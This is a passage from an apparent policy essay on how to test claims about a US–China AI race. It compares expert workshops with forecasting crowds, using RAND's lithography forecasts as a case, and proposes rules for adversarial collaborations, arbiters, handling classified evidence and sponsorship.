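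One recent LEAP wave covered security and geopolitics, so the panel would be convenient for questions about Chinese chips or models. It would be less suitable for asking what the Politburo wants, because the panelists mostly know about AI or forecasting. NNCTA, a network that assesses critical technologies, recommends asking for expert judgments only on questions where people have true expertise, and warns that experts are routinely overconfident even then.

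### One day or five weeks

RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (May 2026) compares two simpler methods, an expert workshop and an online crowd, on a question close to the dispute over export controls. Both groups tried to predict whether China would make its own lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older kind. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines can make the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them.

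The workshop used the Delphi method, which RAND invented in the 1950s. Experts forecast anonymously, see how the group answered, and revise their forecasts over several rounds. Guancha's *兰德想预测中国光刻机的未来，但它问错了问题* (2026), a critical commentary on a Chinese news site, describes the design and the results:

| | Expert workshop | Online crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 80 |
| Time | Three rounds in one day | Five weeks |
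| DUV machines before 1 January 2026 | 25% | 37% |
| EUV machines before 1 January 2030 | 10% | 45% |

The experts included AI governance researchers, advisers on China policy and specialists in chip supply chains. About half of the crowd had a record of accurate forecasts on RAND's platform. But nearly two thirds were under 36, only 34% lived in the United States, and RAND didn't know what most of them had studied or worked on.

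A prototype would not have counted under the rules in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024), which required a machine to process at least 140 silicon wafers an hour, about half the rate of ASML's latest DUV model. Guancha writes that both groups were to assume US export controls would continue. The crowd's published DUV question doesn't include this assumption, so the two groups may have answered slightly different questions.

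According to Guancha, RAND judged that China had missed the DUV deadline and credited the experts with being 12 percentage points more accurate than the crowd. That is just the difference between the crowd's 37% forecast that China would meet the deadline and the experts' 25%. It is very weak evidence that workshops beat crowds, because the experts gave a miss a 75% chance and the crowd gave it 63%, so the result favours the experts by only about 1.2 to 1. ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* (2026) sensibly calls the experts "slightly more accurate".

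The difference might have disappeared if the crowd had stopped forecasting earlier. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024) shows the crowd at 25% in early November, the same figure the experts ended up at. People who first answered in the last week then pushed the crowd's figure up, mostly because they thought political will and money would overcome the lack of time. RAND had also told forecasters that it would not score their answers, which gave them less reason to be careful.

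Another doubt is whether the experts reached their low EUV forecast because the others had better arguments or because the outlier gave in. In the first round, one expert put the chance at 75%, but by the third, all six were between 10% and 15%. RAND had added an open discussion after the first round, which weakens the protection anonymity usually offers. Delphi has been controversial inside RAND before, when *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974) called it unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. A simple precaution would be to ask each expert privately for a final forecast a week after the workshop.

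### Three questions about the same machines

The experts doubted the DUV deadline mainly because they thought there was too little time, and they seem to have been right by a matter of months. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* describes reports from late July 2026 that a state-owned company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year. Tom's Hardware calls this low-volume production, while The Information's headline is *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*. A deadline of 1 January 2027 might therefore have led to a long argument about whether five machines were enough and how fast they worked. Asking forecasters for a probability for each year would have shown how close they thought China was.

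Small changes in wording can produce very different numbers. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 26 people gave an 80% chance of yes on *Will a Chinese-made ArFi lithography machine be used in volume production* (2023), which asks about use "anywhere before 2028". The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from June 2026, puts its milestone for DUV machines in the mid-2030s. Both could be right, because a few Chinese machines could be making simple chips in 2027, while the second forecast is about large-scale commercial production of chips at the 7-nanometre level, the most advanced that China now makes.

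The AI Futures Project used an even simpler method than RAND's workshop. It used ASML's history as a base rate, a starting estimate based on how long something similar took before. For instance, the global industry took 30 years to get from the first DUV research tool in 1988 to commercial 7-nanometre production in 2018. China's main lithography company dates from 2002, which suggests China would reach the same point in 2032. Other starting points gave dates as late as 2038. The same approach suggested 2037 to 2044 for EUV, which supports RAND's experts over its crowd.

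ASML is the only company to learn from, however, and China's situation is different. Chinese engineers already know which approach to EUV worked. They can take apart old ASML machines and hire former ASML staff, and the state is paying. But their suppliers are less experienced, and Chinese chipmakers have preferred foreign machines whenever they could get them. The AI Futures Project lists these differences but doesn't combine them into a final forecast. Its dates are best used as a warning that anyone who expects commercial Chinese EUV machines before 2030 needs a very good reason.

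Guancha mainly objects that RAND asked the wrong question. China already owns hundreds of ASML's DUV machines and can use them to make advanced chips by printing each layer in several passes. How many chips those machines can produce may matter more in the next few years than whether China can build new machines.

This is a good reason to involve opponents even when a simpler method will produce the answer. A supporter and a critic of chip controls could spend two days agreeing on five questions, then put them to a crowd or a workshop. That is only the question-writing part of an adversarial collaboration, but it is the part RAND's project most needed.

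### Breaking up a large question

Crowds are good at predicting specific events in the near future but struggle with the large questions that policymakers ask, according to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020). CSET tried to address this with its forecasting project, Foretell. CSET wrote three scenarios for the AI industry and US–China relations, then looked for things that its 1,000 forecasters could predict, such as the level of trade between the two countries and the size of the Pentagon's AI grants. CSET's *Future Indices* explains that expert predictions are hard to build on because readers can't tell where others might disagree or what evidence would count.

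In one such question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many of the top chipmakers in China* (2020), forecasters estimated how many of five companies would face new export controls in 2021. They gave a 64% probability to none, which was correct. The answer was clear and easy to get, but it gives supporters and critics of export controls almost no evidence about whether the controls work. Someone has to choose small questions that bear on the large one, and if only one side chooses them, the other can dismiss the answers.

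Foretell later moved to the University of Maryland under another name and then to RAND, which relaunched it in September 2024. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) gives the initiative's goal as becoming the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on US policy questions. The initiative was still settling questions in April 2026, including RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much net income will ASML report in Q1 2026?* (2026), but it has since closed and is now a read-only archive. In total, 3,433 people made about 200,000 forecasts on 409 questions.

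RAND's EUV question runs until 2030, but the platform that hosted it has already closed. A test of China's plans could easily outlast its platform too. Before the first forecast, the organisers should name the people who will settle each question, appoint substitutes and set aside money to pay them.

### Recruiting the two sides

Organisers should ask people on each side whose concession they would take seriously, and start by inviting the people they name. These won't always be the most famous or the most extreme opponents. In the 2023 project, each group's forecasts would have changed most if experts of its own kind had changed their minds. A believer in a Chinese race to AGI, for example, is worth recruiting only if other believers would care that this person had changed their mind.

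Participants also have to be willing to give odds, as Narayanan and Kapoor were not, and unsure enough for some result to move them.

Three or four people on each side would probably be enough. One person could drop out without ending the project, and the group would still be small enough to write a joint report. The organisers should add one or two people who reject an assumption that both sides share, such as someone who thinks it makes little difference which country has the best model. To avoid the uneven reading in the 2023 project, each side should choose material for the other, and the organisers should pay everyone for the same number of hours.

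A one-sided team like Team B may be enough for a counter-report that only looks for errors, but a counter-report that reaches its own conclusion needs a team whose members disagree with one another.

### Chinese experts

Some Chinese experts can speak quite freely about engineering. Guancha sided with the pessimistic experts, though it might have been expected to side with RAND's optimistic crowd. It wrote that China's main lithography company had made few real breakthroughs in more than 20 years, and that people tend to overestimate how far political mobilisation can speed up technology.

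Xi Jinping's intentions are a far more sensitive subject. A Chinese scholar who said publicly that the leadership was secretly racing, or that it didn't understand AGI, could risk their career. Chinese scholars who take part may also face hostility in America. Transformer reported that after Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists at a panel on Capitol Hill, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". In the same article, a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said that Washington's talk of a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

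Organisers should ask Chinese experts mainly about things they can discuss safely, such as what a phrase in a plan normally means, how a ministry awards grants or how long a data centre takes to build. Those who prefer to stay anonymous could answer in writing, with only the arbiter knowing who they are. Organisers should never ask for unpublished information, because that could put someone in legal danger.

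Chinese participants also shouldn't make up one of the two sides. Readers would take them for spokespeople, and the participants might feel obliged to act like it. It would be better to treat them as witnesses whom both sides can question. If they all say that China isn't racing, that should count for less than the same statement from people who could safely say the opposite. The arbiter could partly get around this problem by asking for details that don't sound political, such as whether a lab has recently lost chips to another project.

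### The arbiter

The arbiter should have no public position on the claim and no income that depends on the result. Knowledge of forecasting and experimental design matters more than knowledge of China, because both sides will bring China specialists. A forecasting researcher from a country outside the dispute would be a good choice, with a translator both sides accept. Both sides should approve the arbiter before they see any draft questions, so that neither can object later simply because a ruling went against them.

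CSET and RAND know the subject well, but either would be an awkward choice to referee disputes over export controls. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces key work on the controls to people who had overlapped at CSET and a White House science office. Ying Yi Dang, a RAND fellow who helped write the questions for RAND's lithography project, told the RAND Forecasting Initiative that the results would inform "a broader strategy for U.S. leadership in AI". That is a normal aim for an American think tank and doesn't suggest that the forecasts were biased, but a critic of the controls might reasonably want someone else to settle disputes.

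As in Kahneman's protocol, the arbiter should control the data and be free to publish if one side withdraws. It would also help if the arbiter tested the questions on a few outsiders before anyone forecasts. RAND had to clarify its DUV question eight days after opening it. That correction didn't affect how the question would resolve, but a later one could.

### Classified evidence

The main test should use only public evidence, so that anyone can check it and Chinese experts can take part. If a government thinks its secrets would change the answer, it can run a smaller exercise afterwards. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* that forecasting can fit alongside methods intelligence analysts already use, including red-team analysis.

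For such an exercise, the government could give security clearances to two believers, two doubters and an arbiter. The four believers and doubters would write down their odds on the public questions, read the secret files and then give their odds again. The government would publish both sets of odds and keep the evidence secret.

Suppose a believer puts the chance of a large state AGI programme by 2028 at 40% and a doubter at 5%. If they say 42% and 6% after reading the secret files, the evidence adds little, and politicians should stop hinting that it would settle the matter. If both say 70%, Congress has a good reason to ask for more.

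Officials could still steer the result by choosing which files to provide, so the arbiter should be able to ask for others. Publishing even the numbers might reveal something about what the government knows. If so, the government could give them only to the congressional intelligence committees, but the public would then have to trust the committees' account of the result.

### Who should pay

Many people who talk about a race with China stand to gain if others believe them. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, took out a full-page newspaper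 advertisement in 2025 telling President Trump that America had to win "the AI War". In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian AI safety bill would let China take the lead.

Someone accused of exploiting the race for profit can answer that a commercial interest doesn't make a claim false. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but the danger is real. Transformer itself grants that some advocates sincerely believe in the race and have legitimate concerns. A person's financial interest can also follow from their belief. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that reportedly came to manage more than $1.5 billion. The fund may look to a critic like profiting from alarm and to a supporter like a willingness to bet on his own forecast.

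Anthropic may benefit from export controls that restrain its Chinese rivals, and Nvidia loses sales because of them, but neither fact shows whether the controls slow Chinese labs. A sponsor's interest is still a good reason to have someone else choose the questions and participants, because a sponsor can bias a test without lying. For example, it could make the controls look successful by asking only about chip shipments, or harmful by asking only about American firms' lost sales.

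A funder's identity doesn't always predict the conclusion. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the main funder of Transformer, whose article attacks the race narrative. Transformer discloses this, and adds that the foundation also funded CSET and RAND, which it lists among the groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China. The foundation also has close links with Anthropic. Its grantees reach different conclusions, but a critic of the controls could still object if the foundation paid for the whole test.

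For export controls, the best sponsors might be two companies that want opposite answers. Anthropic and Nvidia could each put half the money into an account the arbiter controls before anyone writes a question. Neither would choose participants, see drafts or get its money back if it disliked the result. The companies might still both want to avoid some subjects, so the arbiter should publish any questions the participants proposed and then dropped.

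Such a pair would be harder to find for the claim that China is racing to build AGI. Companies that want defence contracts, looser regulation or tighter controls can all use the claim, and no industry makes comparable money from denying it. Several foundations could instead share the cost under the same rules. Government money would be acceptable if the contract guaranteed publication, but a ministry or agency with a policy to defend shouldn't be the only sponsor.

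### The cheapest method for each kind of claim

The methods below are starting points. If the two sides can't agree on what the result of a simpler test would mean, they need an adversarial collaboration.

| Kind of claim | Example | Cheapest suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quantity that exists now | How many AI chips a Chinese data centre holds | A second team makes its own estimate from the same photographs and sales records | Neither team may know about hidden or rented chips |
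| An event within about a year | Whether Washington withdraws its November 2026 chip rule | A forecasting crowd | Careless wording, or forecasters with little reason to try hard |
| A technology several years away | Whether China will make EUV machines in volume by 2030 | A base rate, then a one-day expert workshop | Few precedents, and pressure to agree |
| The state of expert opinion | When AI experts expect AGI | A repeated survey such as LEAP | The experts may be wrong |
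| The reasoning in one document | Whether a memo against a slowdown overlooks an obvious objection | A colleague who sincerely disagrees, or failing that a devil's advocate | Neither may know the missing facts |
| The meaning of a text | Whether the Five-Year Plan refers to AGI | Two translators who disagree write a joint note | The text may be vague on purpose |
| The effect of a policy | Whether the new chip rule delays Chinese models | A small adversarial collaboration that fixes the comparison and deadline in advance | Few labs to compare |
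| A government's priorities | Whether Beijing puts AGI ahead of other uses of AI | A full adversarial collaboration, with new forecasts every six months | Officials may deceive observers or change their minds |
| A claim that rests on secret evidence | Whether China has a hidden AGI programme | A counter-report by a cleared team with members from both sides | The public can't check it |
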